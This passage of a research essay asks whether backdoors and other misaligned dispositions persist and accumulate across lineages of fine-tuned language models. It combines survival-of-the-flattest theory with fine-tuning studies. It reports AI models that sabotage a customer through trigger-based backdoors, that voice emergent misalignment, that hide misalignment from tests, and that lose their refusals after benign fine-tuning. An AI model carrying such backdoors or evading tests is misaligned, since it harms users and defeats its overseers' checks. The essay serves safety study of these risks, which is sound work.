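# Do hard-to-remove misaligned dispositions accumulate in populations of AI models?

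## What is the worry, and what would have to be true?

Most developers of AI language models start with a model that someone else has trained, train it a little further for their own purpose, and often publish the result, which other developers then modify. Over the years, this produces large families of related models. One possible danger is that unwanted tendencies would persist in these families if they resist further training, while safe but fragile behaviour is lost.

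Suppose thirty companies each train their own version of a base model (a model that serves as the starting point for others), and ten more developers train versions of each of those thirty, making 300 second-generation models. The base model has two dispositions, or tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations. It refuses to help with crimes, and it sabotages one particular customer by leaving a security hole in any program it writes for them. Suppose also that the retention rate, the probability that a disposition survives a round of training, is 0.6 for the refusals and 0.9 for the sabotage. On average, 18 of the thirty first-generation models still refuse and 27 still sabotage. In the second generation, an average of 108 of the 300 still refuse and 243 still sabotage, although none of the later developers wanted the sabotage and most never knew about it.

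The probabilities are invented, but families of this kind exist. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct descendants, and only two of these have descendants of their own. The other 128 models all descend from those two, so whatever training kept or lost in those two models affects most of the family.

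### How one model becomes many

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes this as starting from the parent's weights θ and minimising −Σ log p_θ(y | x) over pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In preference training, people or another model pick the better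 of two answers, and training makes answers like the chosen one more probable.

Low-rank adapters let a developer do any of these with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a typical correction is the product of two thin tables that together hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many.

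A derivative model is one that a developer makes by modifying the weights of an existing model. The methods include fine-tuning, merging (combining the weights of several models) and quantisation (storing weights at lower precision). A lineage is a chain of models in which each inherits from the one before, through weights or training data. Inheritance through data matters because developers often train one model on text that another wrote.

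### Misaligned dispositions

A model is misaligned when its dispositions conflict with what its developers and users intend. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives examples of the dispositions that safety training is meant to instill: refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to gain access or influence.

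A disposition can be present without showing in a given test. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, its answers looked unchanged at most proportions of harmful advice. With the reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned model's answers worsened steadily as that proportion rose. Passing a test after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a disposition is gone, which complicates every measurement of persistence.

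The sabotage in the opening case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the customer's name. This helps the sabotage survive further training, because if the name never occurs in the new data, the sabotage never appears and training cannot correct it directly.

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, which Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. When asked about unrelated topics, the model then said, among other things, that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose.

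### The argument in five premises

Stated exactly, the worry needs all of the following to hold.

1. Developers modify models repeatedly, so that many models stand several rounds of training away from their base model.
2. Modification tends to wear away aligned behaviour, even when nobody intends it.
3. Some misaligned dispositions survive the same modification better than aligned behaviour does.
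4. Derivative models inherit dispositions from the models they come from.
5. Nothing removes the models that carry such dispositions faster than the dispositions persist.

Public records of model families, such as the one Laufer and colleagues compiled, give evidence of how often developers modify models and how many generations a family spans. But the records have gaps, because developers report a model's parent themselves. Ogawa and colleagues point out that this reporting is optional and that no mechanism exists to check it.

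To test whether aligned behaviour wears away, researchers fine-tune a safe model on harmless data and compare its refusals before and after. Kaplan cites one such experiment, in which Qi and colleagues found that even entirely benign data can erode safety training. The size of the loss, and whether it depends on the fine-tuning method, are empirical questions.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison in premise 3. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) summarises *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment which found that backdoors can persist through later safety training. The comparison also requires knowing how much aligned behaviour the same training would have removed. Emergent misalignment raises a different difficulty. Kaplan adopts Giordani's view that it is the erosion of existing alignment and that the model learns no new behaviour. If so,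 a broadly misaligned model is the result of the process described in premise 2, and only attempts at realignment (further training meant to restore aligned behaviour) can show whether that state is hard to reverse.

Inheritance through weights is close to automatic in one sense, since a child model starts from its parent's weights. A fine-tuned model gives raised probabilities to its training examples, and its descendants keep part of the increase. Ogawa and colleagues used these traces to identify the right parent for 74 per cent of models, where guessing would have been right for about one in six at best. But a trace of training data is not a disposition. Gong and colleagues add that similar failures in several descendants do not prove transmission, because the descendants may share some other cause. Experiments that train one model on another's outputs test the remaining route, in which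 no weights are passed on.

Removal is the least settled of the five premises. Developers discard models that fail safety tests, users abandon models that work badly, and new base models displace whole families. But tests can also make matters worse. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated populations of models holding "beliefs", each with a true value to the world and a separate score for how good it looks on an alignment test. Models with better scores left more copies. When a tenth of the starting beliefs were deceptive, meaning harmful but good-looking on the test, such beliefs made up about 32 per cent of those held at the end. Deception fell significantly only when the simulation combined mutation with changing tests and improving evaluators. The simulation contains no real models, and its mutation swaps beliefs at random,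 so no belief is harder to lose than another. Deceptive beliefs spread only because the test was faulty, so the result bears on premise 5 but not on premise 3.

### Three claims that come apart

"Misalignment accumulates" can mean at least three things, and the opening case makes only some of them true.

The weakest claim is that a misaligned disposition persists in one lineage. This can be tested with a single chain of models, but the result depends on the chain's length. At a retention rate of 0.9 per round, the probability that the disposition is still present after ten rounds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

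A stronger claim is that the disposition becomes more common relative to aligned behaviour. In the invented family, the ratio of saboteurs to refusers rises from 1 in the base model to 1.5 and then to 2.25, because each round multiplies it by 0.9/0.6, even though both dispositions become less common. One model can have both dispositions, so the rising ratio doesn't mean that misaligned models are replacing aligned ones. If the two losses are independent, about 87 of the 300 models both refuse to help with crimes and sabotage the customer.

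The strongest claim is that the disposition's share of all models grows. In the opening case it shrinks. The share of saboteurs falls from 100 per cent to 90 and then 81, and their number rises from 1 to 27 to 243 only because the family is growing. A higher retention rate would slow this decline but could not reverse it by itself. For the share to rise, either carriers would need more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as many derivatives as the average model, or the disposition would have to reach models that lacked it. It could do so through merging, training on carriers' outputs, or fresh accidents of the kind that produce emergent misalignment. Entrenchment, meaning a stable or rising share of lineages that carry the disposition despite repeated modification, also needs one of these.

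*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines a trait as taking over if its share of the population tends to one, and as dying out if its share tends to zero. If nothing compensates for the losses, the sabotage dies out in this sense, however slowly. An experiment in which a backdoor outlasts safety training supports the claim about a single lineage but provides no evidence for or against the other two claims.

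### The wider worry about drift

The five-premise argument is one version of a broader concern that the propensities of AI systems will drift as the systems change. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) proposes the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" that, given enough successive modifications, an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned, even if developers select for alignment throughout using fixed, imperfect measures. Under this hypothesis, misalignment builds up because developers correct only what they can see.

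Clymer and colleagues also raise a serious objection to their own hypothesis. Alignment may be a rare and specific condition that random changes tend to disturb, but hidden misalignment is specific too, so some asymmetry must explain why changes would lead from alignment to hidden misalignment and not back. They suggest that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. This would produce drift only if the hidden-misaligned settings of the weights occupy a much larger region than the aligned ones, a path without loss of performance connects the two regions, and long training tends to end in the larger one. As far as they knew, nobody had tested any of this. The same objection applies to the argument about derivative models, but there premise 3 provides a different asymmetry, in how well each disposition withstands change, regardless of how many ways there are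 to be misaligned.

Developers who discard models whose good behaviour fades may unintentionally select for robust aligned behaviour, whereas the worry assumes that aligned behaviour stays fragile. Clymer and colleagues simulate this kind of selection, starting with 10,000 aligned agents. Each agent has its own probability of drifting and a fixed property that determines whether its misalignment would be detectable. At each step, the simulation replaces detectably misaligned agents with aligned ones whose properties are drawn from the current population. Alignment declines only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, because the agents that drift fast are mostly caught early and the slow ones remain. If few of the initial agents drift slowly, more undetectable misalignment builds up before the drift levels off.

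In a small experiment reported in the same post, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on neutral instructions produced little drift towards illegal power-seeking, while in GPT-4o mini misalignment rose and then fell. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis will prove either wrong or harmless in practice, though they don't rule out that it fits more powerful systems better.

Other kinds of drift are not caused by retraining. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that stray from an assigned goal during one long run, under pressure from competing objectives. Their weights stay the same, so no derivative model inherits the change. The philosopher Brendan Kelters, whose argument appears in Durham University's *New paper identifies significant new threat posed by AI proliferation*, expects AI systems to become less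 beneficent as humans lose the power to reward or punish them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model. Once humans stop penalising misaligned systems in the model, selection can favour self-directed types over aligned ones, and the aligned types decline faster when there are more AI generations per human generation. In both cases alignment declines because humans no longer enforce it, not because fine-tuning erodes it.

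### An argument assembled from two fields

The worry about derivative models combines a result from evolutionary theory with separate findings about fine-tuning. In evolutionary theory, "survival of the flattest" means that at high mutation rates, a slower-reproducing but more robust type can displace a faster but fragile one. Fine-tuning can erode safety training, and some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Several works supply parts of this argument. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions under which lineages of models show heredity, variation and differential reproduction, which natural selection requires. Gong and colleagues come closest to the full argument. They list both the erosion of safety properties and the inheritance of risks by descendants, but they do not argue that the robust risks would displace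 fragile alignment.

In a paper about lineages of AI systems, Harris explains survival of the flattest but sets it aside. The standard mathematics assumes that mutation is symmetric, as likely to go from one type to another as back, and Harris considers this inappropriate for AI systems that design their own successors, because design is directional. Fine-tuning by humans is directional too. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that developers tend to change models in similar ways, although the traits compared were documented ones such as licence and language. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, object more generally that where humans plan intelligently, even ruthless market competition need not favour "selfish" traits in AI. Developers may easily remove a disposition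 that withstands random changes to the weights if they train against it, while one that random changes would soon destroy may last for many generations if nobody's training data affect it.

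## When does a hard-to-disturb trait outlast a better one?

A trait has high mutational robustness if it survives most random changes to whatever encodes it, such as an organism's genes. Among organisms that reproduce without sex, a type that copies itself more slowly can outcompete a faster one if more of its mutations are neutral, meaning they have no effect. For more than thirty years, population geneticists gave robustness almost no role in this competition. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, trace the neglect to a formula that Kimura and Maruyama published in 1966. In the formula, a population's average copying rate is e^(−U) times that of its fastest member, where U is the average number of new mutations per copy. Mutation would then reduce every type's growth by the same fraction, so the fastest type would always win. But the formula holds only if the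 fastest type has no neutral mutations.

### Speed multiplied by survival

Wilke and Adami start from a thought experiment in which one mutation in ten is harmless to a fragile type, one in five is harmless to a robust type, and every other mutation kills. If half of all copies carry a mutation, 55 per cent of the fragile type's copies survive and 60 per cent of the robust type's. If nearly all copies carry one, the figures approach 10 and 20 per cent, and the robust type grows twice as fast. If the fragile type copies itself 1.5 times as fast as the robust type, it still wins while mutations are rare, but it loses once more than about 91 per cent of copies carry a mutation.

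In general, let w be a type's copying rate and Q the fraction of its copies that come out undamaged, either because they have no mutation or because they have only harmless ones. The type's growth rate is the product wQ. A slow, robust type B therefore displaces a fast, fragile type A when

w_B Q_B > w_A Q_A.

To find the mutation rate at which this happens, suppose that mutations strike independently and that a fraction f of them do damage. The number of damaging mutations in a copy then follows a Poisson distribution with mean fU, and the chance of having none is Q = e^(−fU). Putting this into the condition and taking logarithms shows that the robust type wins when

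U > ln(w_A / w_B) / (f_A − f_B).

If a fast type has w_A = 1.5 and f_A = 0.8, and a robust type has w_B = 1 and f_B = 0.2, the threshold is 0.405/0.6, or about 0.68 mutations per copy.

| Mutations per copy (U) | Growth of the fast, fragile type (w_A Q_A) | Growth of the slow, robust type (w_B Q_B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
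| 2 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

In a population of limited size, only the ratio of the two rates matters. At one mutation per copy, this ratio favours the robust type by a factor of 1.21 per generation. Starting from equal numbers, the robust type makes up about 88 per cent of the population after ten generations. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the speed advantage, so even a very large advantage does not protect a fragile type if the mutation rate is high enough. If the fragile type copied itself ten times as fast as the robust one, the threshold would rise to about 3.8 mutations per copy.

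Most real mutations fall somewhere between harmless and fatal. Harris models these in an appendix, using a bell-shaped fitness peak and mutations that are random steps, equally likely in every direction. Mutation spreads the population out around the top of the peak, so its average copying rate is lower than the rate at the top. Suppose that ten independent traits affect fitness and that the peak is ten typical mutation steps wide in each. Harris's set-up then implies that the population's average copying rate is about 61 per cent of the rate at the top. On a peak twice as wide, it is 78 per cent, so the narrow peak has to be at least 28 per cent higher for its population to outgrow the one on the wide peak. With a hundred traits, it would have to be about twelve times as high.

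The advantage grows so quickly in this calculation because every added trait brings its own mutations. Wolff and Krug (2009), in *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models*, instead hold the total number of mutations per copy fixed. Their organism has a genome of L positions and keeps its full advantage with up to k errors, but loses it with more. For long genomes, this tolerance recovers a fraction 2√(x(1 − x)) of the growth otherwise lost to mutation, where x = k/L. Tolerating ten errors recovers about 20 per cent of the loss in a genome of 1,000 positions, but only 2 per cent in a genome of 100,000. So a trait gains much from robustness in this model only if it tolerates errors in a sizeable share of the positions that encode it.

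### Experiments with programs and viruses

Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Charles Ofria, Richard Lenski and Christoph Adami tested the prediction in 2001 on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time. From each of forty ancestors, the team evolved two populations for 1,000 generations under the same conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. Programs from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. The team then took the twelve pairs with the largest difference in speed and had the two types in each pair compete at various mutation rates. The faster type was at least 50 per cent faster in all twelve pairs, and more than ten times as fast in two. Wilke and Adami report that the faster type won every time at low mutation rates and died out every time at high ones.

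The experiment used the most unequal pairs, which made it a hard test for the robust programs, so the result is strong evidence that robustness can outweigh speed. But those programs had evolved for 1,000 generations under heavy mutation, which favoured robustness. A misaligned disposition has no such history when it first appears in a model, so it would be robust only by accident or because an attacker designed it to be. The experiment also doesn't show which dispositions are likely to be robust. Wilke and Adami suggest that the programs gained redundancy and gave up highly optimised functions, but they acknowledge that what makes a genome robust is poorly understood.

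Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* and found the same reversal. However, the threshold mutation rate at which it happened depended on an arbitrary detail of the simulation. In the original, the programs in a given pair started every contest with the same randomly chosen priorities for processor time. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each contest, the average threshold rose from about 1.4 to about 2.0 mutations per copy, and one of the twelve pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. RNA viruses mutate faster than almost anything else alive, but they have roughly one mutation per copy or fewer. If the thresholds in real viruses were as high as in the programs, natural populations would never reach them.

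Evidence from living systems came later, in 2006, when Codoñer and colleagues published an experiment with viroids, plant pathogens that consist only of a small piece of RNA. In plants under ultraviolet light, a slow-growing but highly variable viroid gained on a faster-growing, less variable one. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) wrote that this was compatible with survival of the flattest, but that direct proof also required measuring how much mutations harm each competitor.

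Sanjuán and colleagues measured two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. Both had evolved in the same conditions for about 100 generations and had stopped improving. Among 1,000 clones from each, the fast population had the fittest clones but also a long tail of very unfit ones, while clones from the robust population clustered around intermediate values. When the two populations competed directly, the fast one won. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations. The fast population's advantage shrank as the dose rose, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre the robust population won. A second mutagen shifted the results in the same direction. Under the drug, the robust population still had more mutations than the fast one, so its advantage did not come simply from keeping mutations out.

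To find the source of the robustness, the researchers passed 24 lines of each virus through repeated bottlenecks, in which selection could remove few mutations. Harmful mutations did not occur significantly more often in one virus than in the other. But the average harmful mutation lowered the fast virus's fitness by 0.443 on the fitness scale and the robust one's by only 0.061. The simple formula for Q doesn't capture this kind of robustness because it treats mutations as either harmless or damaging. In an AI model, a disposition could likewise persist because training rarely affects it, or because each round of training weakens it only slightly. In the second case, it might pass every test for several rounds and then fail.

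Neural networks can show the same effect. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* describes a simulated population of neural networks that copy themselves at a high mutation rate. Over time, the proportion of mutations that were lethal fell, and the proportion that were neutral or slightly harmful rose. This shows that networks can evolve robustness under selection, but these networks were not language models and nobody fine-tuned them.

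Robust types can also lose. In the simulations in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, fragile types beat robust ones in every pairing except one, where the fragile type could barely sustain itself at the mutation rate used. In the other pairings, robustness helped little because mutation was not yet hurting the fragile types enough. Neither type has to win, since Beardmore and colleagues reported in 2011 that fit and flat types can coexist.

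Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate*, point out that wQ describes growth only in the long run. A new population often starts with a version of the organism that is unusually exposed to harmful mutations, and it suffers extra losses until its members have spread to safer versions. Averaged over possible starting points, its size after t generations is N₀qh^t, where N₀ is the starting size, h is the long-run growth rate and q, between 0 and 1, is the fraction left after the early losses. In two of their simulated populations, q is about 0.25 and 0.70. If the population with the lower q grew 5 per cent faster per generation in the long run, it would still need about 21 generations to overtake the other. The IBM model family that Laufer and colleagues traced has five generations, so a long-run advantage might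 not have time to show.

### From copying rates to shares of models

In the condition for AI models, the retention rate replaces Q, and the average number of derivatives per model replaces w. With the invented retention rates used earlier, 0.9 for sabotage and 0.6 for refusals, models that refuse would need an average of 1.5 times as many derivatives each as models that sabotage just to keep the ratio between the two groups steady.

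That comparison treats aligned and misaligned models as separate types, each of which can only lose its own disposition. But if losing alignment leaves a model misaligned, aligned models turn into misaligned ones. Similarly, in biology, when mutation is heavy enough, a fit type can be entirely replaced by its own damaged descendants, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, show in a very simplified model that this resembles the selection of a more robust species. The damaged mutants act as the robust competitor because further mutation does them little additional harm.

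A chain with two states is the simplest version of this process for AI models. The following numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Let a be the chance that an aligned model's derivative is misaligned after one round of modification, and b the chance that a misaligned model's derivative is aligned. Suppose also that all models have equally many derivatives. If m is the misaligned share now, then after one more round it is

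m(1 − b) + (1 − m)a.

The misaligned share, m, stops changing when the fraction of models that are newly misaligned, (1 − m)a, equals the fraction that are newly realigned, mb. This happens at m = a/(a + b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, misaligned models eventually make up 83 per cent of the population, even though 95 per cent of aligned models have aligned derivatives each round.

The approach to that limit is slow. If every model is aligned at the start, the misaligned share after t rounds is

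a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t],

which comes to about 14 per cent after three rounds, 38 per cent after ten and 80 per cent after fifty. The limit depends only on the ratio of a to b, whereas the speed depends on their sum. If both chances were a hundred times smaller, the limit would still be 83 per cent, but the share after ten rounds would be only half a per cent. A large eventual share is therefore compatible with almost no visible change over the lifetime of a model family, and new base models may replace the family long before the limit matters. Screening that removes misaligned models would lower the limit too.

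The misaligned share rises in this chain because models change from aligned to misaligned more readily than they change back. Natural selection plays no part, since nothing in the chain gives misaligned models more derivatives. The rise depends entirely on a being larger than b, which experiments on fine-tuning and realignment have to establish.

Backdoors behave differently because ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to create a specific response to a specific trigger by accident, so a is close to zero. When a = 0, the limit is also zero, which is why the share of saboteurs in the earlier example could only fall. Suppose 1 per cent of models have a backdoor with a retention rate of 0.9, and the other 99 per cent have aligned behaviour with a retention rate of 0.7. After five rounds, 0.59 per cent of models still have the backdoor and 16.6 per cent still have the aligned behaviour. The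 backdoor is rarer than at the start, but its ratio to aligned behaviour has risen from 1:99 to 1:28.

The remaining 83 per cent of models have lost their original disposition. In the virus and program experiments, viruses or programs that had lost as much would have died or copied themselves slowly. If these models disappeared in the same way, the backdoored models would make up 3.4 per cent of the survivors, more than three times their original share. But a language model that has lost its refusals stays available for download, and other developers may build on it as often as on any other. Under survival of the flattest, a type that is retained more often gains share only if damaged members also leave fewer descendants. That condition holds for most genes, but there is no general reason to expect it to hold for a model's alignment.

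A small but steady supply of new backdoors would change the outcome. Suppose that in each round 0.1 per cent of clean models acquired a backdoor, perhaps from poisoned training data, and 10 per cent of models with a backdoor lost it. The share of models with a backdoor would settle at about 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent lost it each round, the share would settle at about 9 per cent. At a given rate of new backdoors, more robust ones would therefore become more common.

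### What has to hold before population models apply

The calculations so far assume that AI models form a population in roughly the sense that viruses do. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* gives precise conditions under which the standard equations for selection and mutation apply. Each model must keep fixed weights while in use. Its success must depend on its own performance and not on which other models are around. The probability that developers build on a model must be proportional to that success. Derivatives must inherit the parent's traits, apart from changes with fixed probabilities that may depend on the parent's present state but not on its history.

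The heritable trait in that paper is which states of the world a model can tell apart. A disposition to misbehave is a different kind of trait, so the paper's conditions don't automatically apply to it. One condition is that heritable units are discrete. Whole trained models meet it fairly well, because they are separate files that developers copy exactly. The paper counts the many small weight changes within one training run as the development of a single organism, not as generations, so one round of fine-tuning corresponds to one act of reproduction with mutation. Merging fits less well, since a merged model has several parents. The paper regards exchange between lineages as harmless to its conclusions as long as it only speeds up the search for better performance. But merging can also carry a disposition that users don't want into lineages that never had it.

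The link between the trait and reproductive success, w, is weaker. Developers choose a model to build on for its performance, size, licence and cost, and a backdoor that stays hidden affects none of these. Carriers and non-carriers then have the same w and differ only in retention. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* (Wilke) analysed populations in which all working types copy themselves equally fast. Those populations still moved towards more robust types, and their average growth rose in a step each time they reached one. But Wilke gave every damaged copy a copying rate of zero, which is again the assumption that fails for AI models. Unlike a hidden backdoor, aligned behaviour is visible to users and could raise or lower w. A company that runs a customer service line may prefer a model that refuses abusive requests, while hobbyists often look for one that refuses nothing.

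The requirement of a stable mutation process is probably the least realistic. Training methods, popular datasets and base models change from year to year, and with them the chance that a given disposition survives. *Task Ecologies* states that its result would not hold if the tasks that models face changed rapidly, or if engineering altered what developers are aiming for. The paper tested its equations on a population of tiny language models trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and two other books. The changes due to selection fell within the predicted 95 per cent range 96 per cent of the time, but the selection rule was built into the experiment. The paper describes its assumptions as more plausible for such laboratory populations than for commercial models, and it does not claim that today's model ecosystem satisfies them.

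The equations describe average behaviour in very large, well-mixed populations, so they can also be wrong about small ones. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, simulate a game of rock, paper, scissors in which the equations predict endless cycling among the three strategies. In a population of 1,024 players, two of the strategies instead die out through drift, and which one survives is random. *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* adds that robustness does not evolve at all if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate is too small.

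Some model families descend from very few early models. Every later model in the IBM family, for example, descends from just two first-generation ones. At retention rates of 0.6 for refusals and 0.9 for sabotage, there is a 16 per cent chance that both of those models lost their refusals, leaving none for their descendants to inherit, and a 1 per cent chance that both lost the sabotage. The average over many families would follow the equations, but a single family could turn out very differently because of two rounds of fine-tuning.

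### Fine-tuning is not random noise

Mutations in the virus and program experiments occur regardless of whether they would benefit the organism or anyone else. Fine-tuning changes weights toward a chosen goal, so a trait can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to the other.

A standard approximation shows why. Let T measure the strength of a disposition, and let δ be a small change to all the weights at once. The disposition's strength then changes by about

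g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g lists how sensitive T is to each weight and H describes how those sensitivities themselves change. If δ is random noise with an average of zero and variance σ² in each weight, the term g·δ averages out. What remains on average is ½σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which measures how sharply T curves. So under random noise, survival depends on flatness, just as in the theory of mutation.

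In fine-tuning, each small step is δ = −η∇L, where L is the error on the training data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Each step therefore changes the disposition's strength by about −η g·∇L, where g is the gradient of that strength with respect to the weights. These changes don't average out, because successive steps on similar data tend to go in the same direction. Taking 100 equal steps in one direction moves the weights 100 step lengths, whereas 100 random steps typically move them only about ten. Whether the disposition survives therefore depends mainly on whether reducing error on the new data also weakens it. For a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in the data, g·∇L may stay near zero, however sharply tuned the backdoor is.

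This also limits what experiments with random noise can show. Adding noise to a model's weights and checking which behaviours survive best would measure robustness in the biological sense, but fine-tuning on medical questions or computer code could produce a different ranking. Researchers have to measure retention rates under the kinds of training that developers use.

Directed change does not by itself make population models useless. The two-state chain works with any values of a and b, whether random errors or deliberate choices produce them. *Task Ecologies* likewise treats directed engineering as harmless if it only brings a population to the same end state faster. Harris's objection to symmetric mutation applies to the calculation with the bell-shaped peak, but not to a chain in which a and b differ. Directed change is a problem for these models because it varies systematically between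 lineages.

Suppose that half of all fine-tuning leaves a disposition untouched, a retention rate of 1, and that the other half removes it from 60 per cent of the models that have it, a retention rate of 0.4. If each round is of either kind at random, the average retention rate is 0.7, and 0.7⁵ or about 17 per cent of models still have the disposition after five rounds. But developers specialise, and a lineage first fine-tuned on computer code may continue to be fine-tuned on code. If each lineage receives the same kind of fine-tuning in every round, half of the lineages keep the disposition indefinitely and almost all the others lose it. About 51 per cent of models then have it after five rounds, three times as many as in the random case. The same arithmetic applies to refusals and backdoors, which also persist mostly in lineages whose training leaves them untouched.

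## Does ordinary fine-tuning wear away aligned behaviour?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed this for two safety-trained chat models. One of the datasets was Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 everyday instructions with answers generated by an OpenAI model. The team gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly, a similar dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect. Deliberate attacks did far more damage, with ten openly harmful examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 88.8 per cent.

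Experiments on newer models have found that the loss of aligned behaviour ranges from almost none to almost complete. Much of the difference comes from how the developer trains the model.

### How much is lost

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, training either all the weights or only a low-rank adapter. They used another model to judge how often the answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

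| Model and method | Unsafe answers before (%) | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before, after 100, after 5,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 69, 55, 28 |
| Llama, adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 69, 68, 65 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74, 70, 51 |
| Qwen, adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74, 74, 72 |

When the team trained all the weights, 100 examples were enough to remove most refusals. This took only 25 updates, with batches of 20 and five passes through the data. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A Llama model first trained on about 10,000 additional refusals initially gave no unsafe answers, but after training on the same 100 examples, 59.6 per cent of its answers were unsafe.

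Some of these conditions are too harsh to be typical. After 5,000 examples, the fully trained Llama model scored barely above chance on MMLU, and few developers would publish such a model. The Qwen result at 100 examples is harder to dismiss, because that model kept most of its knowledge but gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found little loss with adapters in *Safety Offset Learning*. They trained an adapter for the same Llama model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, this time with 250 updates. The model's average score on a harm scale from 1 to 5 was 1.01 before training and 1.00 afterwards. In a larger comparison, three models trained on 1,000 clean Alpaca examples scored between 1.00 and 1.13 on the same set of harmful requests, and at most 1.69 on two other sets.

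However, adapters do not always protect refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after adapter training on grade-school maths problems. The size of each update also matters. Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to greater safety losses. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005, but that experiment used training examples selected for the damage they do.

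Reinforcement learning may erode aligned behaviour less than training a model to imitate example answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) examines reinforcement learning in which a program can check the answers, as in maths or coding, and a penalty discourages the model from moving far from its starting behaviour. It concludes that this method maintains safety guardrails, and proves that no safety is lost if an answer's reward is statistically independent of its safety. That condition is plausible for arithmetic, but less so for customer service, where complying with a request may itself earn a reward.

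Few experiments include a model that never had safety training, although comparison with one would show how much of the effect of safety training remains after fine-tuning. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, built versions of Llama-2-7B with and without safety training. Before further training, the version without safety training had a harmfulness score of 63.3 per cent and the safety-trained version 3.3 per cent. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, the scores were 55.3 and 32.3 per cent. The gap shrank from 60 points to 23, so fine-tuning removed about three-fifths of the effect of safety training.

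### Why refusals are easy to lose

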